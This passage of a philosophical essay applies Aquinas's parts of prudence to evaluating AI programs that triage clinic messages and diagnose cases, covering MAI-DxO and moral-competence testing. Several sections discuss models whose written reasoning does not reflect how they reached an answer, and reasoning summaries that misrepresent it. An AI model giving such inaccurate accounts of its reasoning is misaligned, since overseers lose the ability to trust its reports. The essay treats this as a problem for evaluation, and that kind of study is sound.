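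Aquinas might assign part of this to circumspection, which compares the means with the circumstances. In his example, showing someone signs of love is normally a good way to win their love, but not if they are proud or suspect flattery. He also says that the possible circumstances of an action are infinite but only a few of the actual ones change what reason should conclude, which is encouraging for anyone writing test cases. An experienced nurse could probably list most of those that matter for a fall: where the patient is, who is with him, and whether he has refused hospital treatment.

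### People misreport their reasons too

People often give the wrong reasons for what they do, so it may seem unfair to hold unfaithful reasoning against a machine. In a 1977 experiment, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson asked shoppers to choose among four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers strongly favoured the pair on the far right, but when asked why they had chosen it, none mentioned its position.

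Aquinas's requirement also concerns the use of reason, not the ability to report it. A nurse who sends the father to hospital because of something in the daughter's tone, and later tells a colleague it was because of the blood thinner, may have made a good decision despite misreporting her reason for it. If her mistaken report doesn't show that she reasoned poorly, a program's mistaken report doesn't show that the program did either.

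The nurse explains her decision after making it, and everyone knows that memory is fallible. A reasoning model, though, writes its steps before the answer, so they look like the working that led to it. If they aren't, the model is more like a student who copies a neighbour's answer and then fills in plausible working. An examiner can't give that student marks for the method, even if the answer is right.

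The clinic also depends more on a program's explanation than on a nurse's. It can judge a nurse by her training, her references and years of colleagues watching her work, so her account of one decision is a small part of the evidence. With a newly installed program, the written reasoning may be most of the evidence the manager has. And a program's hidden bias affects every patient at every clinic that uses it, not just one nurse's patients.

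On the other hand, a machine's hidden reasons are much easier to uncover. In an afternoon, a judge can show a program the same message two hundred times, with and without the paramedic brother, and it won't remember the earlier trials as a nurse would. So unfaithful reasoning should count more heavily against a machine when the judge has only its explanation to rely on, and much less when the judge has tested what changes its decisions. After such testing, the clinic might reasonably use a program whose explanations are poor, as it might employ a good nurse who can't explain her decisions, but it shouldn't present those explanations to patients as the reasons for the advice.

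## Judging the three parts together

A judge can test the clinic's program for understanding, shrewdness and reason separately, but in a real decision each part uses what another has supplied. When the program gets a message wrong, the judge has to find out which part failed, and the reply alone seldom shows this.

### The order of the steps

Aquinas describes the order in question 53, article 3, on the vice of rushing into action. He compares deliberation to going down a staircase, with reason at the top and bodily action at the bottom. The steps between are memory, understanding, shrewdness, reasoning and docility. If impulse or passion carries someone past these steps, they fall headlong.

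On the staircase, shrewdness means considering what may happen next, which is slightly different from finding a middle term, its task in question 49. In the father's case, the nurse does both when she guesses the cause, because a cause usually indicates what to expect. If she guesses that he has a bleed, she will expect him to get worse, perhaps well before Thursday. If she guesses that he is dehydrated, she will expect him to improve once he drinks.

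Her guess that he may be bleeding inside the skull is also the premise from which her reasoning starts. This seems to conflict with Aquinas's claim that understanding supplies the minor premise. One solution is to put another syllogism before the one about the bleed: if someone's life may be in danger, somebody must find out why; this man's life may be in danger; so somebody must find out why. Understanding supplies the minor premise here, and shrewdness then finds the cause, which becomes the minor premise of the syllogism about the bleed. Aquinas doesn't add this earlier syllogism, but adding it preserves his claim that the whole process has its source in understanding.

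An early mistake can therefore make the later steps look bad too. If the program misreads the message as being about the appointment, it has no reason to look for a cause of the confusion, and it may reason soundly in offering a slot on Friday. A judge will see no sign of any of the three parts in that reply, though only understanding has failed. A later step can also hide an earlier mistake, as when the program named an allergy as the cause but still told the daughter to call an ambulance.

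Aquinas's staircase leads down, but a person can go back up to an earlier step. Once the nurse has thought of a bleed, for example, she may return to "a bit muddled", which she had passed over, and see how serious it is.

Suppose each part works in 90% of the messages where the parts before it have worked. All three then work in about 73% of messages (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). A program with perfect understanding and shrewdness that reasons correctly 73% of the time would have the same overall success rate, but only its reasoning would need repair.

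In article 2 of the same question, Aquinas classifies a lack of reason under hasty deliberation, and a lack of understanding or shrewdness under negligence and inconstancy, which are failures to command the right action. The second grouping is a useful warning that a failure to act can result from a failure to understand the situation. If the program leaves the daughter's message in a queue until Monday, the manager may blame the queue, when in fact the program failed to identify the message as urgent.

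### Fast and slow thinking

In *Thinking, Fast and Slow*, Kahneman divides thinking into System 1, which is quick and automatic, and System 2, which is slow and deliberate. Many readers will have this simpler scheme in mind and may be tempted to assign understanding to System 1 and reason to System 2, then test a program by switching its written reasoning off and on.

The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a document on artificial and human intelligence that denies that AI can think, gives the comparison some support. It quotes Aquinas's article on reason to distinguish intellect from reason, and its note 18 cites Kahneman's book as a modern view that echoes parts of the distinction. AI researchers also use Kahneman's two systems. *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a survey of reasoning models, likens ordinary language models to System 1 and reasoning models to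 System 2.

The match is partly right. Aquinas thinks a person can judge a particular case at once, and that reasoning involves moving from one thing to another. A program that answers in a single pass has no written steps in which this movement could happen, while a reasoning model has many.

But the three parts don't match the two systems one to one, because understanding, which grasps a starting point, and shrewdness, which guesses a link, are both fast. Suppose the program misses the father's bleed in a single pass but finds it when allowed to write a page first. The judge can tell from this comparison that the extra steps helped, but can't tell whether the program used them to notice the danger, to think of the bleed or to draw the conclusion.

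Speed is also a poor guide to what a network is doing. GPT-6 Astra can connect four or five facts without writing anything, and by any ordinary standard that is moving from one thing to another. Written reasoning can also contain understanding and shrewdness. A model may write half a page about rescheduling and then remark that the father has just started a blood thinner, which it has noticed rather than inferred.

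Kahneman's System 1 also differs from understanding and shrewdness in that it produces bad intuitions as well as good ones, whereas Aquinas ties both virtues to a *right* estimate. A quick wrong answer can therefore come from System 1, but it shows neither virtue. So a judge who calls a program's fast answers "intuitive" has described, at most, how they were produced, and has not shown that they deserve trust.

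The mistake can be expensive. If the clinic's manager blames all the errors on fast thinking, the obvious remedy is to buy a model that reasons for longer. That may well help a program that draws bad conclusions, but it will help much less if the program starts from a misreading, as with the pictures in *Humanity's First Exam*.

### Finding the step that failed

A better method is to give the program what one part should have contributed and see whether it can do the rest. The procedure and numbers below are invented for illustration.

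The judge collects 20 decisions that experienced nurses agree were wrong, including both needless ambulances and missed emergencies. The judge resubmits each message unchanged a few times and replaces any that the program now gets right, since those errors may have been accidents. Then the judge adds to each message one sentence that gives the right reading of the case. For the father, it might be "The main concern is that his life may be in danger". For the patient whose blood pressure "fell nicely", it might be "She is reporting good news". The added sentence doesn't mention a cause or an action.

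The judge keeps that sentence in the messages the program still gets wrong and adds the link, such as "He may be bleeding inside the skull".

| What the judge supplies | Newly corrected | Still wrong | Probable fault in the corrected cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| The right reading of the case | 12 | 8 | Understanding |
| The right reading and the link | 5 | 3 | Shrewdness |

The remaining three look like faults of inference, because the program had both the reading and the link and still reached the wrong decision. But the judge should first check that the program has the general principle. If it has never learned that bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, it lacks a major premise that skill in inference would not supply.

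A serious weakness of the procedure is that one hint may give away the next. Someone who hears that the father's life may be in danger will look for a dangerous cause, and may call an ambulance without finding one. Some of the 12 corrections may therefore be due to shrewdness, or to a crude rule of calling an ambulance whenever there is danger.

The judge can measure part of this problem by starting again with the original 20 messages and supplying only the link. Suppose this corrects 16 of them. The reading and the link together corrected 17, so the reading adds only one correction when the program already has the link.

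| Hint | Corrections when given alone | Corrections it adds to the other hint |
|---|---|---|
| Right reading | 12 | 1 |
| Link | 16 | 5 |

On these figures, the judge could blame understanding for one to 12 of the errors, and shrewdness for five to 16. This isn't surprising, since saying that a man may be bleeding inside the skull also implies that he is in danger. The three errors that remain after both hints don't depend on the order of the hints. They are the firmest result, but with only 20 decisions, the true share of such errors could be anywhere from about 3% to 38%.

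It also helps to try an empty hint, such as "Please read this message carefully". If that alone corrects four of the errors, the program could already read those messages correctly and needed only a reminder. Where the reading hint works, the judge can again ask the program for the most useful question to put to the daughter, to see whether it identified the bleed or sent an ambulance without identifying it.

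A related method is to reveal a case in stages and mark each stage. Rao and colleagues did this in a study that scored models on five areas of clinical reasoning, according to HealthDay's *Large language models perform poorly for differential diagnosis* (2026). Fierce Healthcare's *Gen AI chatbots continually struggle with differential diagnoses* reports that 21 models worked through 29 standard cases. All of them reached the correct final diagnosis more than 90% of the time but did poorly at the differential diagnosis, the list of causes that could explain the symptoms.

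That list is where a doctor most needs shrewdness. By the end of a staged case, the examination and tests have excluded most of the alternatives, so a right final answer may require little conjecture. A clinic that looked only at the final score would choose its program on the evidence least like the daughter's message. (A poor list isn't always a poor guess, though, because a model may leave out causes that it has good reason to think unlikely.)

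Rao and colleagues combined the five scores by plotting them as the corners of a pentagon and using its area, so that weakness in one kind of reasoning lowers the total more than it would lower an average. A judge with three scores could use the area of a triangle in the same way, or multiply the scores.

| Understanding, shrewdness, reason | Average | Triangle, as a share of the largest possible | Product |
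|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.49 | 0.34 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.45 | 0.24 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0 | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0 |

Multiplying the three scores fits Aquinas's idea of an integral part best, because a house needs a roof however good its walls are. If each score is the part's success rate when the earlier parts have worked, the product is the share of messages in which all three work. But even the product doesn't show which part is weak, so the clinic should see the separate scores.

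### A system that guesses, tests and infers

Microsoft's diagnostic system, MAI-DxO, is a good real example of the three parts working together, because it has to guess at a cause, decide how to test the guess and draw a conclusion from the results. *Science* published the main study in October 2026. An earlier version, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the design.

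The study turns 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of interview. The doctor or program begins with two or three sentences about a patient, and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model holds the full case file and reveals only what they ask for. If they order a test that the published case doesn't mention, this model makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" would reveal that the inquiry was off course. Physicians who reviewed 508 of its answers thought eight might be inappropriate and found none that leaked the diagnosis.

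MAI-DxO has one language model play a panel of five doctors. The first keeps a list of the three most likely diagnoses and updates their probabilities. The second picks the tests that would best distinguish between them, and the third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. The fourth objects to wasteful tests, and the fifth checks the panel's work for consistency. After a debate, the panel asks a question, orders a test or gives its diagnosis.

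The clinic case, which uses invented numbers, can show how the list and the tests depend on each other. In it, the panel considers asking the daughter whether her father hit his head.

| Possible cause | Probability before asking | Chance of "yes" if this is the cause | Probability after "yes" | Probability after "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed inside the skull | 50% | 90% | 75% | 12.5% |
| Infection | 30% | 30% | 15% | 52.5% |
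| Low blood sugar | 20% | 30% | 10% | 35% |

To get the figures for "yes", the panel multiplies each starting probability by the chance of that answer, which gives 0.45, 0.09 and 0.06, and then divides each product by their total, 0.60. This is inference, and a computer can do it without error. But reason can be applied only to the causes already found through shrewdness. If nobody on the panel had thought of a bleed, the same arithmetic would have split all the probability between infection and low blood sugar, and a "yes" would not have changed the probability of either.

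The last column also shows that the most likely cause doesn't by itself determine the right thing to do. If the daughter says no, infection becomes the most likely cause, and a system that must name one cause would name it. But her father should still go to hospital, because a one-in-eight chance of a bleed inside the skull is far too high to ignore.

EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO found the expected diagnosis in 83% of the journal's cases. Physicians found it in 36% when they could use textbooks and online references, and in 22% when they couldn't. On a set of more typical emergency department cases, the system scored 80% and physicians 47%.

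These are large differences, but the physicians were generalists who worked alone. As IT之家's *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026) points out, cases like the journal's normally go to specialists or to teams from several fields, and the study included neither. The emergency cases are a fairer comparison, and in them the system's lead falls from 47 points to 33. Some of the journal's cases may also have been in the models' training data. Nori and colleagues held back the 56 most recent cases partly for this reason, but newer models may have been trained on them too.

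The panel's contribution is harder to judge. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 alone got 78.6% of the cases right and ordered tests and visits worth $7,850 per case. With the panel, it got 79.9% right for $2,397, or 85.5% for $7,184. So the panel's clearest benefit with o3 was reaching about the same accuracy with far less testing. Across models from several companies, the panel raised accuracy by 11 points on average. IT之家 reports that the 2026 study also attributes much of the improvement to stronger underlying models. Yesil (2026) makes the same point in *Microsoft Diagnostic AI Beats Generalists On Hard Cases*.

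The five roles may not correspond to working parts, because one model writes all the lines and might reach the same diagnosis without some of them. Removing a role and running the cases again would show whether that role matters. Nori and colleagues also built a version that diagnoses from the opening sentences alone. The gap between its score and the full system's roughly measures how much the questions and tests add to the first guess.

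Of the three parts, the study tests understanding least. Each of the journal's cases opens with a short summary written for a diagnostician, and the player starts with the task of finding a diagnosis. The model that holds the file answers in clinical language, so it would report "confusion" where the daughter wrote "a bit muddled today". It also fills gaps in the record, whereas Yesil notes that real hospital work is full of noise and missing data. MAI-DxO might do very well with the father's case and still not have recognised from a request about Thursday that there was a case.

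The study also doesn't test the decision itself. It counts a diagnosis as correct if the patient's care would stay largely the same, which is closer to practice than requiring an exact match. But nobody treats the patient, so the scores can't show whether anyone would have recovered. The simulation charges money for a test but lets no time pass, though the father could get worse while he waits for a scan. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, Gustavo Carneiro, a professor of AI, objected similarly that the models in a separate *Science* study offered second opinions on diagnosis and didn't make decisions in real time or manage patients.

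Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will talk to MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with those of physicians who evaluate the same patients independently. Microsoft has given no start date. Because patients will speak in their own words, this will be a much better test of understanding, particularly if some of them come in to ask about something else.

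## Whether the resemblance amounts to shrewdness

If MAI-DxO does well in Boston, even with patients who came in about something else, its guesses will have been quick, accurate and based on real links between the facts. Many philosophers and theologians would still say that the system had only imitated shrewdness. Others would question whether a nurse does anything very different.

### Function, experience and conscience

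In *Antiqua et Nova*, the Vatican argues that intelligence in people is a faculty of the whole person, while in AI the word means the ability to produce suitable responses, however the system arrives at them. The Turing test relies on this second meaning, because it counts a machine as intelligent if nobody can tell its behaviour from a person's. The Vatican concludes that AI can perform tasks but can't think.

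Pope Leo XIV (2026) takes the same view in *Magnifica Humanitas*, an encyclical about AI. He writes that AI systems "merely imitate certain functions of human intelligence", though often faster. He says they have no body or moral conscience, feel no joy or pain, and don't understand what they produce.

Some of these claims are about function, meaning what a system can do and how it does it, and others are about experience or conscience. They need separate answers because a system could guess well without experience or conscience.

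The Vatican says that AI is confined to a "logical-mathematical framework". That is true of the machinery, since a network does nothing but arithmetic, but we can't infer from it what the arithmetic can achieve. A nurse's brain is confined to electrochemistry, and nobody could work out from this whether she will think of a bleed. The Vatican would reply that her mind is more than her brain, but even if that is true of the nurse, it doesn't establish any limit on arithmetic. The Vatican also says that AI cannot "currently" replicate moral discernment, and the word "currently" means that later tests could overturn the claim.

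Leo XIV warns that statements about AI soon go out of date and that even the designers have only a limited understanding of how their systems work. He says developers "cultivate" these systems more than they build them, so the internal representations remain unknown. This is in tension with his statement that the systems merely imitate, because we can't tell how much a network differs from a nurse without knowing what happens inside the network. Researchers have also begun to find out. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed a model's representation of pre-eclampsia, which the prompt had never mentioned, the model proposed a different question. A parrot that had learned to repeat a doctor's questions would have no such representation.

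His better argument doesn't depend on how the systems work internally. He says they lack understanding because they lack the "affective, relational and spiritual perspective" through which people grow in wisdom. This is a claim about experience, and no test of the clinic's program could refute it, since the program might find every bleed without feeling anything.

But it isn't clear that shrewdness requires feeling. Aquinas defines it without mentioning how a right estimate feels. Someone who has watched a parent become confused may well be quicker to see what is wrong with the daughter's father. That would explain how people often become shrewd, but it wouldn't show that the experience is part of shrewdness. A doctor who has never been seriously ill can still be very good at recognizing serious illness.

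The broadest claims are about conscience. Leo XIV says that AI systems don't judge good and evil, grasp the ultimate meaning of situations or bear responsibility for consequences. The Vatican adds that a human being can discern with prudence but a machine can't. If they are right, a machine can't have prudence in the full sense, which in any case needs right desire. It could still have something that prudence needs. A burglar who sees a full letter box and correctly guesses that the family is away has made a quick and accurate conjecture without help from conscience. The nurse can likewise suspect a bleed without grasping the ultimate meaning of the father's situation.

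The Lyceum Institute's *Consensus on Artificial Intelligence*, which draws on Aquinas and Heidegger, proposes the name "Intelligence Simulator" instead. It argues that people who call a machine intelligent because it solves problems are mistaking a part of intelligence for the whole. That is a fair objection to the word "intelligence", but it has much less force against calling a machine shrewd, because that claim credits the machine with only a part. The Institute itself grants that human intelligence includes problem solving and accurate association, and showing that these aren't the whole of intelligence doesn't show that a machine lacks them.

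### Virtue in an artifact

Other Thomists start from what a machine is. Tabaczek (2024), in *Virtuous AI?*, first tests a deliberately thin definition of virtue as a stable and reliable disposition to exercise some power in varying circumstances, which helps the agent grow towards perfection. His example is a text-correction program that begins with a general dictionary and, after much use, starts to recognize words missing from it and patterns in irregular verbs. The new disposition comes from repeated action, as virtues do in people. The thin definition applies even though the designer chose the program's purpose.

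Even this definition is harder to meet than it seems, because "growth towards perfection" is easy to understand only in something that has a good of its own, such as a tree or a person. When a text corrector improves, it catches more mistakes, which is good for writers, but it is hard to say in what sense the improvement is good for the program.

Tabaczek finds that machines fall short of the full definition at roughly this point. A human being has an ultimate end, which they can discover and freely choose, whereas a machine's goals come from outside, through its programming. A machine is also an assembly of parts rather than a single natural thing. For Aquinas, human virtue resides in the mind, which depends on an immaterial soul. Tabaczek concludes that properly human virtues are impossible for machines in principle. He grants that arguments from what computers can't yet do may fail as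 the technology improves, but this argument doesn't depend on what they can do.

He nevertheless allows for "machine-based" virtues, and names shrewdness as one part of machine-based prudence. His example of such prudence is a medical system that judges soundly how to treat a particular patient. He says each machine-based virtue would need its own careful definition. Machine-based shrewdness might be defined as a reliable disposition, acquired in training, to quickly find the link between the facts of a new case without being given it, in the service of an end that people have set.

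The last clause is a smaller concession than one might expect. Shrewdness takes the end as given and looks for what connects the facts, so it matters little who chose the end. The source of the end matters more for understanding, which has to get the end right. A nurse whose clinic tells her to clear the queue can see that this is the wrong aim when a man's life is in danger, and can ignore the instruction. A program trained only to clear the queue might make excellent guesses while still pursuing the wrong aim.

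Tabaczek also discusses Robert Audi's distinction between acting *in accordance with* a virtue and acting *from* it. Audi takes this from Aristotle, who says we can judge the products of a craft by themselves, but a just act is fully just only if the agent knows what they are doing, chooses the act for its own sake and has a firm character. Shrewdness falls between craft and justice. Like justice, it requires a firm disposition, so one lucky guess doesn't count. But a doctor who makes a diagnosis to impress colleagues may be just as shrewd as one who makes it out of kindness. If motive doesn't matter in the doctor's case, lacking a motive can't disqualify the program.

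### Predication

Another Thomist argument begins with predication, which is applying a general idea to an individual, as when someone says "this man is bleeding." Any actual bleed has a size and a place, but the idea of bleeding has neither, so Thomists argue that the idea isn't material. They infer that whatever grasps it must have an immaterial power. People acquire such ideas by abstracting them from the individual things they meet.

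Chatbots also write sentences that apply general words to individuals, so the argument might seem to give them immaterial minds. Tang (2025), in *Thomas Aquinas, Artificial Intelligence, and AI-Generated Music*, cites Edmund Lazzari's answer that chatbots don't really predicate anything. They produce statistically likely strings of text, whereas a person has abstracted the idea from things outside language. Ocampo Ponce (2025), in *Redes neuronales artificiales (RNA)*, similarly argues that neural networks can't abstract because their form is material, and material forms have only passive powers.

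This matters for shrewdness, even though shrewdness deals with particular cases such as the father's bleed. In the strict sense, shrewdness finds a middle term, and a middle term has to be general. "Bleeding inside the skull" links a principle about everyone who may have such a bleed to a fact about one man, and it has to mean the same thing in both places. If the program can't predicate, it has no middle terms, so it isn't shrewd in the strict sense, however often it is right.

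This argument doesn't apply to shrewdness in the broad sense, because people can find the fitting thing to do without forming a sentence about it. The person who grabs the toddler's coat, for example, doesn't need to predicate anything. So even if a version of the argument were sound, the program could still be shrewd in this broad sense.

It is harder to decide whether the argument is sound. The pre-eclampsia features became active for a woman described in a new prompt, so they don't seem to have been a record of one patient. They also led the model to ask about a symptom worth asking about in anyone with the condition. That is a good part of what a general idea does in a diagnosis. A Thomist can reply that responding to many things of a kind isn't the same as knowing the kind, just as a lock opens for every key of a certain shape without knowing the shape. The features are still particular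 numbers in a particular computer, whereas Aquinas thinks the human intellect works without any organ of its own.

The point about things outside language is weaker now that many models take in photographs as well as text. A Thomist may answer that a photograph also reaches the model as numbers, and that the model abstracts no natures from them. Both sides could then accept every experimental result and still disagree.

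### The prudence of animals

Aquinas's own psychology allows a more modest comparison between people and machines. He assigns the judgement of particulars to the cogitative power, which is a bodily sense. Part of what a prudent person does therefore depends on an organ, so being material doesn't by itself rule out a network's having some likeness to that part.

In *Of Prudence, Considered In Itself*, an objector cites Aristotle's remark that some animals have a natural prudence, and argues that human beings must then have prudence by nature too. Aquinas doesn't deny that animals have something like prudence, but replies that their ways of reaching an end are fixed, which is why all the animals of one species act alike. Human ways can't be fixed like this, because reason knows universals and so extends to "an infinity of singulars". He adds that a natural inclination always leads to something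 fixed, whereas the means in human affairs vary endlessly with the people and the business concerned.

A trained network has features of both. Its copies all have the same weights, so they behave even more alike than birds of one species do, apart from any randomness in how the program selects words. But its habits come from training, not nature, and they aren't a list of fixed responses. The chess network, for example, could solve puzzles it hadn't seen before.

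The tests on artificial chess boards showed that the network's ability has limits, so we should be careful about classing it with humans. Chess masters have limits too, since they lose most of their advantage when someone scatters the pieces at random. Aquinas's remark that experience reduces endless particular cases to a limited number also fairly describes what training does for a network.

So breadth alone doesn't separate the two sides. Aquinas's contrast also depends on how human beings can go beyond the usual cases, by applying a universal to something unlike anything they have met. The test with Quarlidan, the invented tablet, requires a similar ability, because the program has to apply a general fact to one man's fall. A program that does this reliably, and changes its advice when the man is already in the waiting room, isn't following a fixed way to an end. Judged by its behaviour,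 it is closer to the nurse than to a bird building a nest.

Nobody seems to have published this comparison. Stedman (2021), in *Cognitive Science Models*, comes fairly near it by arguing that the psychology of Aristotle and Aquinas can incorporate the theory and findings of connectionism, which models the mind with neural networks. But using Aquinas's remarks about animal prudence to classify a machine's guesses extends his ideas in a way Aquinas might have rejected.

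Aquinas held that the human inner sense differs from an animal's because it works under the influence of the intellect. *Aquinas on Animal Cognitive Action in Light of the Texts of Aristotle* (2021) summarizes his position that only intellectual beings grasp the natures of things. If a network has no intellect, it can't have the human version of this sense. Ocampo Ponce goes further and says that machines lack even the sensory powers of other primates.

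The intellect's indirect influence on the network, through text written by people with intellects, isn't enough for the network to share in reason. A well-trained guide dog refuses to step off the kerb in front of a car, even when its owner tells it to go forward. The trainer's reason shaped that habit, and the dog applies it to cars and streets the trainer never saw, but Aquinas wouldn't conclude that the dog shares in reason.

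The guide dog is a good objection to the claim that a network has a cogitative power. But it is compatible with a limited likeness, and is even an example of one, since the dog quickly finds what is fitting in a new situation. "Shrewd" may still be only a metaphor here. Tang quotes Andrew Davison's remark that a metaphor may owe as much to the speaker's ingenuity as to anything the two things share. To call a program shrewd, however, is to predict that it will find the link in cases nobody has shown it, and that prediction can fail, whereas calling the sea angry tells a sailor no more than calling it rough. This suggests that the nurse and the program share at least a disposition, even if it has a very different basis in each.

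### If people only recognize patterns too

Herbert Simon held that intuition is nothing more than recognition. If so, a program that recognizes the same familiar pattern as the nurse is doing the same thing she does, rather than imitating her.

Leo XIV says that machine learning is unlike human growth because it is only "statistical adaptation based on data and feedback". But that description largely fits Kahneman and Klein's conditions for skilled intuition in people, and it also fits Aquinas's inner sense, which improves with experience.

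The Lyceum Institute denies that human knowing is pattern recognition on a larger scale, and distinguishes familiarity from knowledge in the full sense. Knowing somebody after years of living together is different from knowing what a human being is, which involves something universal. The distinction is real, but it is a better reason to deny that science is pattern recognition than to deny that shrewdness is. A nurse's ability to recognize a sick patient owes a great deal to familiarity, and people don't value it less for that.

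Aristotle's example of the moon is harder for Simon's theory to explain. The man who realized that the moon gets its light from the sun had no other moons to compare it with. Perhaps he had seen a lamp light one side of a ball and applied the same pattern to the moon. Calling this recognition doesn't explain how he noticed that the moon is like a lamplit ball. Simon's theory works well for the hundredth case of a bleed, but to cover the first case that anyone ever explained, it needs either an addition or a definition of "recognition" so broad that it includes every discovery.

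Even if all human guessing were recognition, shrewdness would still differ from mimicry, because it also matters which pattern the guesser has recognized. The network that read the hospital's mark on the X-ray was good at recognizing a pattern, but it was the wrong pattern. People make the same mistake. A receptionist who has learned that confident callers usually get urgent appointments may come to hear confidence as urgency. Simon's view therefore rules out separating shrewdness from mimicry by whether the guesser is a person or a machine. It still lets us separate guesses based on the cause of a problem from guesses based on something that merely accompanied it, and both people and machines can make either kind.

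### Competence and its facsimile

Haas and colleagues look for a line of this sort by testing. *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (*Nature*, 2026) describes the facsimile problem, which is that a model may imitate moral reasoning without genuine understanding. According to the UAB Reporter (2026), which interviewed co-author Joshua May, the group distinguishes moral performance, or giving appropriate answers, from moral competence, or giving them based on morally relevant considerations.

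The same distinction applies to guessing. A program performs well if it names a bleed when there may be one, and it is competent if it does so because of the blood thinner, the fall and the confusion. May and his colleagues think competence is probably the best evidence that a system will keep performing reliably when many people use it. A clinic therefore has reason to care about competence even if nobody there is interested in the philosophy of mind.

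Other researchers describe the facsimile problem in noticeably different ways, and each description calls for different evidence:

- *Whether the model reasons about the problem or reproduces patterns from its training data.* This is how *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) puts it. New cases are the obvious test.
- *Whether the process behind an answer has the same structure as the reasoning that the answer appears to reflect.* According to *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026), the design of language models doesn't guarantee this. Testing it means intervening inside the network, or at least changing its inputs one at a time.
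- *Whether the model has stable commitments.* *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* is concerned with this, and proposes measuring it by structural conditions instead of by comparison with human answers.

The lack of a guarantee means only that a good answer doesn't prove good reasoning; a given answer may still have come from it. If "genuine understanding" means something beyond all three parts of prudence, no test on the list would detect it.

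Haas and colleagues recommend adversarial tests, with questions that the models haven't seen and that they would tend to get wrong by guessing from appearances. Techedt's *Google proposes a new method to test whether AI understands ethics* describes one of their examples. A man donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The child will be the son's genetic half-brother, so the case looks like incest, but nobody has had sex with a relative and the child's genetic parents needn't be related. A model that condemns the plan as incest has probably reacted to the resemblance.

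They also want testers to vary each case in ways that matter and ways that don't, which is the idea behind minimal pairs. May's examples are that lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but not when it is part of planning a surprise party, and that it makes no difference whether one lies on a Monday or a Tuesday. Testers need to vary the form of the question too. In one case the group cites, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether the format was multiple choice or a brief open reply.

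Kasat and colleagues suggest a sharper version, using dilemmas where the most high-minded reply conflicts with the right action. It is meant to detect "moral ventriloquism", their term for a model picking up the language of mature moral reasoning in training without the development that normally lies behind it. At the clinic, the daughter might add that her father says he is fine and doesn't want any fuss. A reply about respecting his wishes would sound admirable, but his confusion may be why he is refusing help, so somebody has to find out whether he can still make that decision. A program that instead praises his independence and moves the appointment is only imitating the language of good advice.

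The Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* argues that leading models are probably better at moral reasoning than the median person, and that by all appearances they have the moral perception that once seemed out of reach. It invites sceptics to try any moral problem on a highly capable model. This is a sensible way to overcome a prejudice, but the facsimile problem is about whether appearances can be trusted, so a good conversation can't solve it. May doesn't think current systems have moral competence, though he thinks future ones might.

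In *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, Zhu and Lazar (2026), the latter of whom also worked on the experiment with buried facts, return to *MoReBench* and its experts' lists of criteria to offer a more careful defence. A model might leave a consideration out of a particular answer even if it can identify that consideration as relevant. Zhu and Lazar therefore gave the models the experts' task of writing the list, and measured how much of the experts' lists the models' lists covered in 100 cases.

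| Model | Experts' points covered in a list | Experts' points covered in an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 89.0% | 70.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 88.0% | 68.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.2% | 53.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6% | 71.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81.2% | 54.4% |

The experts also missed more than twice as many of the models' points as the models missed of the experts'. Of the experts' criteria, 44% broke the benchmark's rule that criteria should be general. When Zhu and Lazar rewrote the criteria to follow the rule, the models' scores rose by 18.4 points on average, so some of the earlier poor results came from the marking.

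Zhu and Lazar are right that neither a poor answer nor a good one proves whether a model is competent. But the table also gives a reason for caution, because Llama 3.1 8B, a small and old model, wrote better lists than Gemini 2.5 Pro and gave much worse answers. Knowing what might matter is evidently common and takes little ability. A program that lists forty possible causes of confusion will nearly always include the right one, but a shrewd person hits on the cause that fits this patient. The daughter didn't ask for a list, so what the program brings up without being asked for one is better evidence of shrewdness than what it can list on request.

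Outsiders may also find it harder to check how a model reached its answer. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* notes that companies increasingly encrypt their models' written reasoning and instead show summaries that can misrepresent it. Outsiders judging such a model have to rely almost entirely on varying the cases.

### What evidence could settle

One way to sort these disagreements is to ask who would have to change their mind if a program passed every test for ten years, including tests with new illnesses, invented drugs and misleading messages.

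May would change his view if a system passed the tests, since he already allows that a future system might be competent. The Vatican would have to reconsider its claim about what AI can't currently do, at least if the tests covered moral discernment. Tabaczek could accept that the system had machine-based shrewdness and still hold that human virtue is impossible for machines. Someone who holds that networks can't predicate wouldn't have to change their view, because their argument doesn't imply that a network would fail the tests.

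| Question | Could evidence settle it? |
|---|---|
| Does the guess depend on a real link or on a shortcut? | Yes, by changing the link and watching the answer |
| Does the skill extend to cases unlike those in training? | Yes, for the kinds of case that someone has tested |
| Does the program adapt the means to the circumstances? | Yes, with varied cases |
| Is human shrewdness nothing but recognition? | Partly; the rest depends on how widely one uses "recognition" |
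| Does AI have moral competence? | Partly; people must first agree on what it is |
| Is a representation that serves many cases a universal idea? | No |
| Does shrewdness require experience, or an end of one's own? | No |

Whether a model has moral competence depends partly on how the term is defined, so two researchers could agree on every test score and still disagree about the answer. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* points out that if only agents capable of motivation, responsibility and concern for others can have moral competence, current models don't have it. MINT Research's *Language Model Moral Competence* finds the same difficulty in the tests, which are based on different definitions of competence and so lead to different conclusions about the same models.

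Shrewdness is slightly easier to judge, because Aquinas left definitions of it. Evidence could show that a program is shrewd in his broad sense. For the strict sense, evidence could show that something in the program functions as a middle term, as in the pre-eclampsia case. But anyone who thinks that only an immaterial mind can have a term will call this an imitation, and no experiment will show that they are wrong.

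The program would find the same number of bleeds whichever side is right about that last question, but the answer could affect other things, such as whether it makes sense to blame the program for missing one.
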